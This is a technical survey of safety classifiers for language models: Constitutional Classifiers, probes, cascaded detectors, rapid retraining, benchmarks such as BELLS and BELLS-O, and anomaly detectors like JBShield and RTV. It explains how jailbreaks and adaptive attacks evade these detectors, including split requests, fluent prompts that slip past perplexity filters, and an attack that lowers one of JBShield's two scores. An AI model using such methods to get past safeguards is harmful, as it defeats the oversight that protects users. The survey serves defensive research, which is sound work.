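Detectors also still miss many unsafe prompts in multilingual tests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 flagged 58% of the unsafe prompts in one multilingual set and 29% in another, although about 95% of the prompts it flagged in each set were unsafe.

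### Training from written rules

Llama Guard's developers needed people to label every example, which is slow when a new kind of misuse appears. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead wrote a list of rules, which they call a constitution, and had language models generate examples from it. Their main published constitution, on chemical weapons, prohibits help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most dangerous chemicals, and explicitly permits topics such as household chemicals and school chemistry. It also classes other crimes as harmless, because this detector is meant to detect only misuse related to chemical weapons.

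The training data came from a sequence of steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which its developer never trained to refuse, wrote questions covering every permitted and prohibited category.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removed refusals, because a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the detector the wrong lesson.
4. Software and language models varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and applying known jailbreak methods, sometimes several at once.

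The researchers then added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors and fine-tuned two detectors. The input detector judges the prompt by predicting the words of a verdict, much as Llama Guard does. They also trained it to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model.

The output detector has a harder job. Customers see an answer as the model writes it, so the detector has to produce a score at every token. Its training data, however, has only one label y for the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). For an answer of T tokens, training reduces

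loss = λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the detector's estimate, after t tokens, that the full answer is harmful. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the model close to what it learned in its first phase of training, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

A service can't take back text it has already shown, and once it stops an answer it doesn't restart it. In use, therefore, only the highest score so far matters. Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training towards that quantity:

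p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s), over all s up to t

where z_t is the raw score at token t and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would receive any correction.

### The first automated test

Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both detectors from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions by combining published jailbreaks, ideas from their own testers and text transformations. They kept only attacks that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, since some transformations garble the question so badly that no model could answer it.

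The main test used 5,681 attempts whose methods didn't appear in the training data. An attempt succeeded if no detector blocked it and the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer, including at least two distinct harmful topics. The detectors reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and with them in place no single transformation worked on all ten questions.

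The 86% was measured on a collection of jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence about harmful requests in general. The attacks were also static, although some came from earlier attempts to get past such detectors. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds based on performance on the same collection, so the 4.4% may be slightly too low.

A detector could do well on this test and still act too late, after the user had read the dangerous part. To check for this, the researchers cut each answer at the token where the output detector would have stopped it, and had a language model grade the text up to that point. That text was harmful in about 1.2% of the 10,000 attempts.

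The detectors added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and slightly increased refusals of ordinary traffic. They made more errors on specialist questions, wrongly flagging 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 1.5% of those from a general exam collection. Larger detectors made fewer of these errors at the same robustness, so part of the problem is that small models are not capable enough at advanced chemistry to distinguish research from weapons work.

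### What the training data has to contain

Several of the paper's experiments removed or changed one component at a time. Including the synthetic harmless examples improved detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though every version also trained on the ordinary conversations. Harmless examples help a detector catch attacks because the developer sets its threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. A detector that confuses homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks.

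More training data, more kinds of transformation and a larger starting model also helped. Starting from a model that already had safety training made the detector worse. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such a model already applies a broader definition of harm, perhaps treating any mention of explosives as dangerous, and that this interferes with learning the constitution's narrower one.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes the first open-weight detectors built by this method, relies even more on harmless examples. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. Language models generated most of a collection of about 1.26 million prompts from these subcategories. Each harmful subcategory is paired with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different purpose, so a detector that had only learned to spot alarming words would get one of the two wrong.

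### Judging the answer together with the question

The 2025 system was vulnerable because one detector saw only the question and the other saw only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could make each half look innocent on its own by scattering the request through harmless material or by having the model disguise its answer.

Their replacement, the *exchange classifier*, checks the prompt, then checks each new portion of the answer in light of everything before it. It needed no special training, since the existing input detector worked when given both the prompt and the answer. Paid testers found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. However, the model now checking the answers was larger than the old output detector, and the total cost of detection rose by 50%.

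A detector that is given the prompt along with the answer can also rely on the prompt too heavily. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained an open-weight detector to score answers token by token, with the prompt as context. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The detector got only 13.9% of the pairs right, because it had mostly learned to judge the prompt.

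This happened because 98% of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the detector could reduce its loss without using the answer. This shortcut does little harm when the question is plainly criminal and the service would block it anyway, but it does much more harm in security or medicine, where an alarming question often has a safe and useful answer.

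Lenin and colleagues corrected the fault with 106,043 new answers. They paired every safe answer with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly and became harmful partway through. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%. F1 combines the share of harmful answers flagged with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers designed the new data partly around errors on those same benchmarks.

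Two failed attempts are as informative as the success:

- The team first relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, without adding unsafe twins. The false-positive rate halved, but the detection rate dropped by 17 percentage points, apparently because the detector began to treat whole topics as safe.
- In another version, different models wrote the safe and unsafe twins. Accuracy on matched pairs jumped from 13.9% to 88%, yet the average F1 score rose by only 0.16. The researchers suspect that the detector had partly learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

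Synthetic data makes that second kind of error easy to miss, because a detector can score very well for the wrong reason if its test examples come from the same generators as its training examples.

### Screening cheaply, then checking carefully

The exchange classifier took too much compute to run on everything, and nearly all traffic is harmless, so Cunningham and colleagues put a small detector in front of a large one. The small detector scores every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the large detector, which decides whether to block them.

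Let the large detector cost c₂ per exchange and the small one c₁, and let e be the share of exchanges that the small detector passes on. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e · c₂

In their system, the small detector cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large detector's cost, c₂, is 1, the combined cost is 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43, less than half the cost of running the large detector on everything. The small detector accounts for 77% of the combined cost (0.33 of 0.43), so it is the obvious place to look for further savings.

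A false alarm from the small detector uses a little computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so its threshold can be low. The threshold needs to be low because an attack that the small detector misses never reaches the large one. Suppose the small detector passes on 98% of attacks and the large one catches 95% of those. Together they catch 93%, slightly less than the 95% the large detector would catch alone at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues set the small detector's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collection.

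### A probe in place of the small detector

Probes can do the screening with almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate detector with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Their probe has the same form as the basic linear probe. Its raw score at token t, before σ, is

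z_t = w · a_t + b

where a_t joins the activations from all the answering model's layers. Two changes made this workable for answers that arrive one token at a time.

The researchers first averaged the raw scores over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

The probe averages its scores over M = 16 tokens, which prevents one stray activation from blocking a harmless answer. For example, if one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it each score −3, that token alone would give a harm score above 0.99, but the average of −2.3 gives 0.09. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

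They also changed the loss. Many harmful exchanges start harmlessly, but every token in them carries the label "harmful". An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving a low score to an innocent opening, and would push it towards an uncertain 0.5 on openings that harmful and harmless exchanges share. The new loss is

loss = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

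where the lower sum runs over all scored positions s. The weight w_t is largest where the probe is most confident of harm, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate there.

In an invented example, an exchange has just two scored positions, an innocent opening at z̄ = −4 and a later passage at z̄ = 2. If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary average loss is 2.07, nearly all of it from the opening, which the probe judged correctly. The weighted loss is only 0.14, so training does little to raise the opening's score. If the exchange is harmless, the later passage's high score is a false alarm. The weighted loss is then 2.12, compared with an ordinary average of 1.07, so training corrects the false alarm more strongly. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag ends the answer.

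Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with fine-tuned detectors on about 7,000 attempts by human testers whose work was not in the training data. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe did better than the small detector and almost as well as the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe when it used all layers, and more succeeded when it used fewer. Averaging and weighting each helped alone, and using both worked best. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned detectors, which matters because scientists already received more than their share of false alarms from the earlier system.

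### Combining detectors that make different errors

Adding a second detector helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. If two detectors each miss 4% of attacks, only 0.16% get past both when their errors are independent, but the full 4% get past when both miss the same attacks.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of detectors ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The probe's ranking was less similar to the large detector's than the two fine-tuned detectors' rankings were to each other, although all of them had been trained on similar data. A weighted average of the probe's and the large detector's raw scores stopped more attacks than either did alone, and clearly more than a combination of the two fine-tuned detectors. The researchers chose the best weights on the test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, but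 equal weights did almost as well.

In the final system, the probe scores everything. When its score passes a threshold, the large detector also reads the exchange, and the decision depends on

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × large detector's score

The cost fell at each step after the exchange classifier:

| System | Computation relative to the 2025 design |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output detectors | 100% |
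| One large detector for the whole exchange | 150% |
| Small detector, then large detector | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and large detector together | 3.5% |

Part of the saving came from more efficient models. Updating the large detector alone cut its cost to about a third. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The comparison on 7,000 attempts can't settle this, since none of those testers was trying to beat a probe. Chua and colleagues' results give a reason for doubt, because two of three known attacks on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's internal harmfulness signal. A probe that depends on such a signal would weaken too. Adaptive attacks would be needed to test whether this happens to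 the Claude probe.

### Retraining after a new attack appears

Any fixed detector will eventually miss an attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) asked how quickly a developer can start catching such an attack after seeing only a few examples of it.

They took six published jailbreak strategies and revealed between one and a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful goals. Five defences learned from this material:

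- search patterns that a language model wrote to match the attacks
- a simple classifier trained on numerical summaries of prompts
- similar attacks shown to the detector as examples alongside each new prompt
- a protective text appended to every prompt
- fine-tuning of the detector, Llama Guard 2.

The researchers tested each defence on three answering models. One test set used the same variants of the six strategies with new harmful goals. Another used variants the defence had never seen, to imitate attackers who adjust an old method after a developer blocks it.

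Fine-tuning the detector worked best. With one example per strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on seen variants and 93.6% on unseen ones. These are relative reductions, so an attack that had worked 50 times in 100 would work about 0.2 times in 100 if the variant was familiar and about 3 times if it was new. Search patterns did nearly as well on familiar variants but lost much more of their effect on new ones, as expected of a method that matches surface features.

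Most of the gain came from the imitations. When the detector learned only from the original examples, 12% of attacks in the two test sets combined succeeded. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, about 1.3% did. Using the strongest available model to write the imitations, instead of the weakest, lowered attack success by about 40%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, partly because, as Peng and colleagues note, the training included harmless conversations from the same collection as the test.

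These results support rapid retraining against variations on a known attack. The researchers chose the "unseen" variants in advance, and nobody attacked the retrained detector. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system learns might design attacks around it. Rapid retraining also depends on the developer noticing successful attacks soon after they happen. It may be acceptable against fraud, where an offender usually needs many conversations, but it is a poor main defence where a single answer could do great damage.

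Later developers have made retraining routine. Lenin and colleagues describe weekly attacks on a system that runs both HaloGuard detectors, in which each successful attack is traced to the detector that should have stopped it. A developer who uses a constitution can add a rule for a new threat and generate new training data from it. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false alarms the same way, by adding harmless categories that a previous version had wrongly blocked.

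Fixing one weakness in a detector can create others. When Lenin and colleagues fine-tuned their detector on corrective examples alone, its average F1 score fell from 72.8 to 69.1. Mixing the corrections into the original data and retraining from scratch gave 70.7. The detector improved only when they averaged the corrected weights with the original ones, which kept most of the correction and restored the detector's ability to separate safe from unsafe at a single threshold. Sharma and colleagues recommend keeping a set of tests for each known type of jailbreak and running it on every new version, since a detector can improve overall while becoming vulnerable to an old attack.

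## Benchmark comparisons of trained detectors and general models

A detector may catch the attacks in its test set because it has learned what jailbreaks usually look like, rather than what makes a request harmful. A benchmark can distinguish these possibilities by varying the harmfulness of requests independently of their wording. It can also test whether specialised training is worthwhile by giving the same prompts to a general model with no detector training.

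### Harm or familiar wording

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tests detectors with a benchmark called BELLS. It combines three levels of harm (benign, borderline and harmful) with two ways of asking, plainly or inside a jailbreak. There are 990 plain prompts, 330 at each level, and the harmful ones cover 11 categories with 30 prompts each. More than 5,000 variants disguise the plain prompts by altering characters in the text, wrapping the prompt in a story, or having a model rewrite it repeatedly. Harmless requests in jailbreak wording are the most revealing cases, because a detector that responds to meaning should let them through.

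The researchers tested five products. Four were Lakera Guard, LLM Guard, LangKit and Meta's Prompt Guard. The fifth, NVIDIA's NeMo, gives a general model (here GPT-3.5) detailed instructions for judging prompts. Six newer general models received only a short instruction to output 1 for harmful or 0 for benign. Some of the results were:

| System | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Plain harmless prompts flagged | BELLS score |
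|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| Mistral Large | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's main table has the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round, as its breakdown by category makes clear.)

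LLM Guard flagged four fifths of the disguised harmful prompts and almost none of the plain ones. It also missed every prompt written in some simple character encodings. Some products had learned to recognise familiar jailbreak templates rather than harmful content. According to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a blog post about the same tests, they flagged any question in such a template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

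Detectors that catch only jailbreaks, as LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to, can still be useful, because the answering model may refuse a plain harmful question by itself. A commenter on the post argues that honest users rarely write jailbreaks, so blocking all jailbreaks would affect few of them and would stop unsophisticated attackers. The benchmark's developers reply that people writing fiction also use elaborate prompts. A more serious problem is that an attacker can change the jailbreak text around a harmful question.

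In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, Prompt Guard's detection rate depended on the form of the harmful prompt. It caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, but missed 94% of the prompts from each of two automated attack methods and all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali.

Further training can create new shortcuts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, a later version, to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material a model will read. Between the first and third passes through the training data, the detection rate rose from 87.6% to 92.9%, but the false-positive rate rose from 0.05% to 4.7%. The detector had begun to classify text partly by the website it came from. The F1 score rose slightly, from 93.4 to 94.1, so it did not reveal the increase in false positives.

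### What a single score rewards

The BELLS score combines the three rates in the table:

score = ¼ · D_plain + ¼ · D_disguised + ½ · (1 − F)

D_plain and D_disguised are the detection rates, and F is the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. D_disguised is itself a weighted average, which keeps the 3,557 harmful story prompts from far outweighing the 60 prompts that a model rewrote.

Half of the score is for not raising false alarms, which favours detectors that are slow to flag. LLM Guard's score is

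¼ × 0.002 + ¼ × 0.799 + ½ × 1 = 0.70

and 0.50 of that comes from leaving plain harmless prompts alone. A detector that never flagged anything would also score 0.50. DeepSeek V3 ranks above Mistral Large although it caught fewer harmful prompts of both sorts, because it had about 10 percentage points fewer false alarms.

A heavy penalty for false alarms is reasonable because nearly all real traffic is harmless, but F measures them too leniently. It excludes harmless requests in jailbreak wording, so the score doesn't penalise a detector for blocking the hot chocolate recipe. The plain harmless prompts are also very easy; one asks whether the model likes going to the movies. Another commenter on the post points out that general models often interpret harm too broadly, and such easy prompts would not reveal this. With only 330 prompts in the set, even a detector with no false alarms could have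 a true false-alarm rate of 0.9%, far above what a large service can accept.

Wang and colleagues' overall ranking has a similar weakness. It averages five measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: attack success, the share of attacks that passed the detector, added delay, graphics memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard came first with about 0.83 because it is fast and small, even though 59.7% of attacks passed it. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before judging a prompt, came last with about 0.51, but it had the lowest average attack success, 13.5%, compared with 23.7% for the unprotected Llama-3-8B.

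The separate measures are more useful than the ranking. For example, when given only the prompt, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless questions that sounded alarming. When it was also given the answer, it wrongly flagged less than 5%.

### Newer detectors

Mariaccia and colleagues tested few products, in January and February 2025, and had no access to the detectors that the leading laboratories use internally. GPT-4 also helped label the prompts, which may have given it an advantage. The result is therefore weak evidence that trained detectors are worse in principle.

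A successor covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, used 1,100 plain harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, and again gave the general models a one-line instruction. This time the best trained detectors matched the best general models:

| System | Type | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
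| Qwen3Guard 8B | Trained detector | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| WildGuard | Trained detector | 92.5% | 0.3% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Trained detector | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 64.6% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Trained detector | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Scores vary far more within each type than between the best trained detector and the best general model, so a system's type is a poor guide to how well it will do. Scores also depend on settings. Qwen3Guard's figure counts its "controversial" label as harmful, and would otherwise be 82.3%. With a longer instruction instead of the one-line version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 percentage points more accurate, while GPT-5.2 was less accurate.

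Waibl and colleagues also found that a detector can recognise which model wrote a test prompt instead of whether the prompt is harmful. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored 97%, well above the other systems, but an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the harmful prompts. After another model paraphrased those 380 prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

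The trained detectors flagged a median of 50% of harmless requests in jailbreak wording, compared with a median of 14% for the general models. Lakera Guard caught 95% of the disguised attacks but also flagged 82% of these harmless requests, while GPT-5.2 caught about 90% of the attacks and flagged 16% of the harmless requests.

This comparison is limited because Waibl and colleagues ran each trained system only on its main purpose. The only trained systems they tested on disguised requests were five specialised jailbreak and injection detectors. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which did so well on plain requests, were not tested on disguised ones. The test shows that detectors built to spot jailbreaks still react to wording, but not that general models beat the best trained detectors of harmful content on disguised requests, which would matter most to a developer choosing between them.

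The trained detectors did better than the general models on prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92% of injections with 0.3% false positives, while no general model caught more than 69%. But the general models had instructions to look for harm, and an injected instruction isn't necessarily harmful in itself.

In most of the pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, the newer or larger model mainly raised fewer false alarms rather than catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 78% of the disguised attacks and its predecessor 77%, but false positives fell from 26% to 14%. This suggests that general ability is not the main factor in catching attacks.

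### Unseen attacks and other languages

Testing on new prompts can reveal that a detector has overfit to public test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared detectors' performance on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Every detector did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B's score fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while that of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

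The new prompts were also harder because they hid the harm in their context, while the public ones were mostly explicit. Qwen3Guard's drop therefore reflects both unfamiliar prompts and harder ones. Its strong result in BELLS-O, where the researchers wrote many of the harmful prompts themselves, suggests that it can handle new wording when the purpose of the request is explicit. Granite's smaller drop shows that a trained detector doesn't inevitably lose as much as Qwen3Guard did.

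Translation has a similar effect. In Wang and colleagues' Bengali test, 95% of the harmful prompts got past Llama Guard, 80% got past WildGuard and 35% got past GuardReasoner when each read only the prompt. Few of these misses led to harm, because the unprotected Llama-3-8B gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of the prompts. A more capable answering model with better Bengali might give more useful help.

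BELLS-O includes harmful requests in several languages for which little training text exists. The general models caught a median of 80% of them, and the specialised jailbreak detectors 17%. Broad language training probably explains much of this difference, since a detector can't classify a request in a language it can't process. General models also have weaknesses. When the researchers turned requests into pictures made of typed characters, 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half.

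Both BELLS benchmarks use single messages. Wang and colleagues also tested multi-turn conversations, including an attack in which cooperating models plan and revise their approach. This attack succeeded between 64% and 97% of the time, depending on the guardrail, compared with 91% against the unprotected model. Good results on single prompts are therefore weak evidence that a guardrail will stop an attacker who can send several messages.

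### Tests of what models answer

A general model that is good at detecting harmful prompts may still answer them. Mariaccia and colleagues asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. The two responses conflicted on about 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. The paper's abstract presents these figures as harmful requests that the models answered, but they also include requests that a model called benign and then refused. The figures are therefore upper limits on the share of all prompts that a model called harmful but still answered.

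The data company Scale AI tested only the answers. Oathout and colleagues report that in September 2026 it gave six models 1,849 human-written cyber misuse prompts. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for gaining a model's cooperation. A language model judged the answers, counting one as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model and below 1% for the two best.

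These figures measure behaviour and don't show what the models detected. The open-weight model may have recognised many of the requests it helped with, and a model could score below 1% by refusing nearly every security question. Oathout and colleagues also treat refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and their method includes checks for it, but the violation rates were published without matching over-refusal rates.

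Greater capability doesn't guarantee better behaviour either, so developers have to train for it deliberately. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models against 19 attack methods and found that newer models were not consistently safer, with some Qwen3 models doing worse than the Qwen2.5 models they replaced.

### General ability or specialised training

Mariaccia and colleagues took their title from the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. They argue that misuse detection, like other abilities, improves as models improve. Some later evidence supports this. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with detailed instructions had an F1 score of 84.4, compared with 80.4 for gpt-oss-safeguard, a detector that OpenAI trained from its open-weight gpt-oss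 models. However, Gemini caught more attacks (87% against 74%) while a smaller share of its flags were correct (82% against 89%), so the difference in F1 may partly reflect how readily each system flags a prompt.

A developer can combine general ability with specialised training, as Constitutional Classifiers do and as Mariaccia and colleagues themselves recommend. The products that did worst in BELLS lacked both a capable starting model and training on the full range of harm, so we can't tell from their results which of these gaps caused the failure.

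Comparing a detector with the model it was trained from is more informative. In BELLS-O, gpt-oss-20b caught 62% of plain harmful requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the detector trained from it, caught 89%. Both had almost no false positives. gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model not trained as a detector, caught 93.5%. Training and size each helped a great deal, but the gain from training is uncertain because the two smaller models received different instructions and the researchers left out about a fifth of the prompts for gpt-oss-20b, on which it gave no usable verdict.

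Training a classifier on a general model's activations may make better use of what the model has learned than fine-tuning the whole model. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) trained such classifiers and compared them with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard detectors built from the same general models. The classifiers scored substantially higher on standard benchmarks. This supports part of the bitter lesson, since the general models already contained the information, but extracting it still required training on labelled examples.

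The content of those examples affects whether a detector learns meaning or wording. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a small detector for Russian, disguised both the harmful and the harmless training prompts, as SDGO does. One small detector may also be limited in how much it can learn. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 32,460 human-labelled samples in 15 categories of harm. They concluded that different threats need different boundaries, that these boundaries interfere with one another inside a single detector, and that sending each case to a specialised detector works better. If that result holds up, it favours more specialisation.

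Trained detectors are also cheaper to run. In BELLS-O, checking 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers cost about $0.95 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.011 with Qwen3Guard 8B on a rented processor that handled many requests at once. For a service with 10 million such exchanges a day, the daily cost would be about $9,500 with GPT-5.2 and $110 with Qwen3Guard. Very small detectors also respond faster. The one in *GLiGuard* had up to 16.6 times lower latency than larger detectors.

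A commenter on the BELLS post objects that a model checking its own traffic would roughly double a service's computing bill. The benchmark's developers suggest using a cheaper model from the same company, which they guess would add about 10%, though they had not tested it. Anthropic's fine-tuned detectors and probes add about 1%, so a developer with heavy traffic and good training data has little reason to rely on a prompted general model for every message. Prompting makes more sense where traffic is light, or where a form of misuse is too new for anyone to have training examples.

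## Experiments on detecting unusual behaviour

Unlike the detectors described so far, which learn from examples of harm, anomaly detectors learn what normal use looks like and flag departures from it. Researchers have looked for such departures in prompt text, the answering model's activations, and patterns across many requests.

### Odd text

Perplexity filters, which date from 2023, were among the first anomaly detectors for language models. They calculate perplexity from the probability that a reference model gives each token. For a prompt of n tokens,

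perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A prompt's perplexity is 20 if the reference model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1 in 5,000. The filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets by looking at ordinary prompts.

GCG, the best known of the early automated attacks, uses the model's internals to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply. This search usually produces gibberish, and a perplexity filter detects that gibberish rather than the harm in the request. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) explains that later attacks that write fluent prompts, such as PAIR and AutoDAN, can get past the filter.

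Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can also hide a short strange passage. If a prompt has 20 gibberish tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 and 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, its overall perplexity is only about 35. A developer can score short stretches separately, but then a pasted error log or a list of part numbers may also trigger the filter.

### Odd activations

A prompt that reads normally may still produce unusual activations. To measure how unusual, researchers often use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data while allowing for the cloud's shape:

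d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of measurements for the new prompt, and μ is the average of these lists for normal prompts. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table showing how much each measurement varies and how the measurements vary together.

Here is an invented example with two measurements, the strength of a refusal signal at a middle layer of the model and at a late layer. Across normal prompts, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so a prompt with a high value at one layer usually has a high value at the other. The formula then becomes

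d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36

A prompt with values (2, 2) has d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 4.4, so its distance is 2.1. A prompt with values (2, −2) has d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40, so its distance is 6.3. Both prompts are the same straight-line distance from the centre, and each value is only two standard deviations from average, but the second prompt is unusual because its two values rarely occur together.

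### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield detects jailbreak prompts from a model's activations. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, each at a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama-3-8B, even for attacks modified to lower the harmful-content score.

Derya and Sunar designed an attack on JBShield with full access to the model and the detector. JBShield had detected 98% of ordinary GCG prompts but detected almost none of the adapted ones. Because JBShield required both scores to be high, the attack had to lower only one. In the strongest of the five main settings, the search found a candidate prompt for 88 of the 100 requests, and about 47 of those prompts (53.4%) evaded detection and drew a harmful answer. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer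 examples did not stop the attack.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), takes 15 measurements, one at each of three layers for each of the last five tokens of the prompt. Each measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. RTV calculates the mean and covariance of these measurements separately for 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly harmful ones. The score for a new prompt is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer group.

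"Normal" therefore includes plain harmful requests, which RTV leaves for the answering model to refuse. RTV looks for prompts that resemble neither group. The adapted prompts resembled neither because the attack controlled the refusal signal at one layer but not how later layers processed it.

With the threshold set to flag about 5% of the calibration prompts, the detection rates were:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
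|---|---|---|
| Adapted to JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| IJP | 91% | 96% |
| Five other known attacks | 97–100% | 100% |

RTV is weakest against AutoDAN and PAIR, the fluent attacks that also defeat perplexity filters. Derya and Sunar found that PAIR's prompts produce activations close to those of harmless prompts. JBShield did better on these attacks partly because it uses 30 examples of each attack type for calibration, while RTV uses none.

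The researchers then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its measurements and threshold. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The attack has to suppress refusal while imitating the activation pattern of harmless prompts, but suppressing refusal moves the activations away from that pattern.

This result is promising, but it covers only one model, and the search stopped after 600 steps per prompt. Other researchers gave an attacker more access than this test allowed and defeated Mahalanobis detectors that read raw activations. The false-positive rate is also far too high for automatic blocking. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were an attack and RTV caught every one, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be for real attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, RTV detected 81% of the prompts adapted to JBShield.

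### Following activations through the layers

A detector can also follow how a prompt's position changes from layer to layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts.

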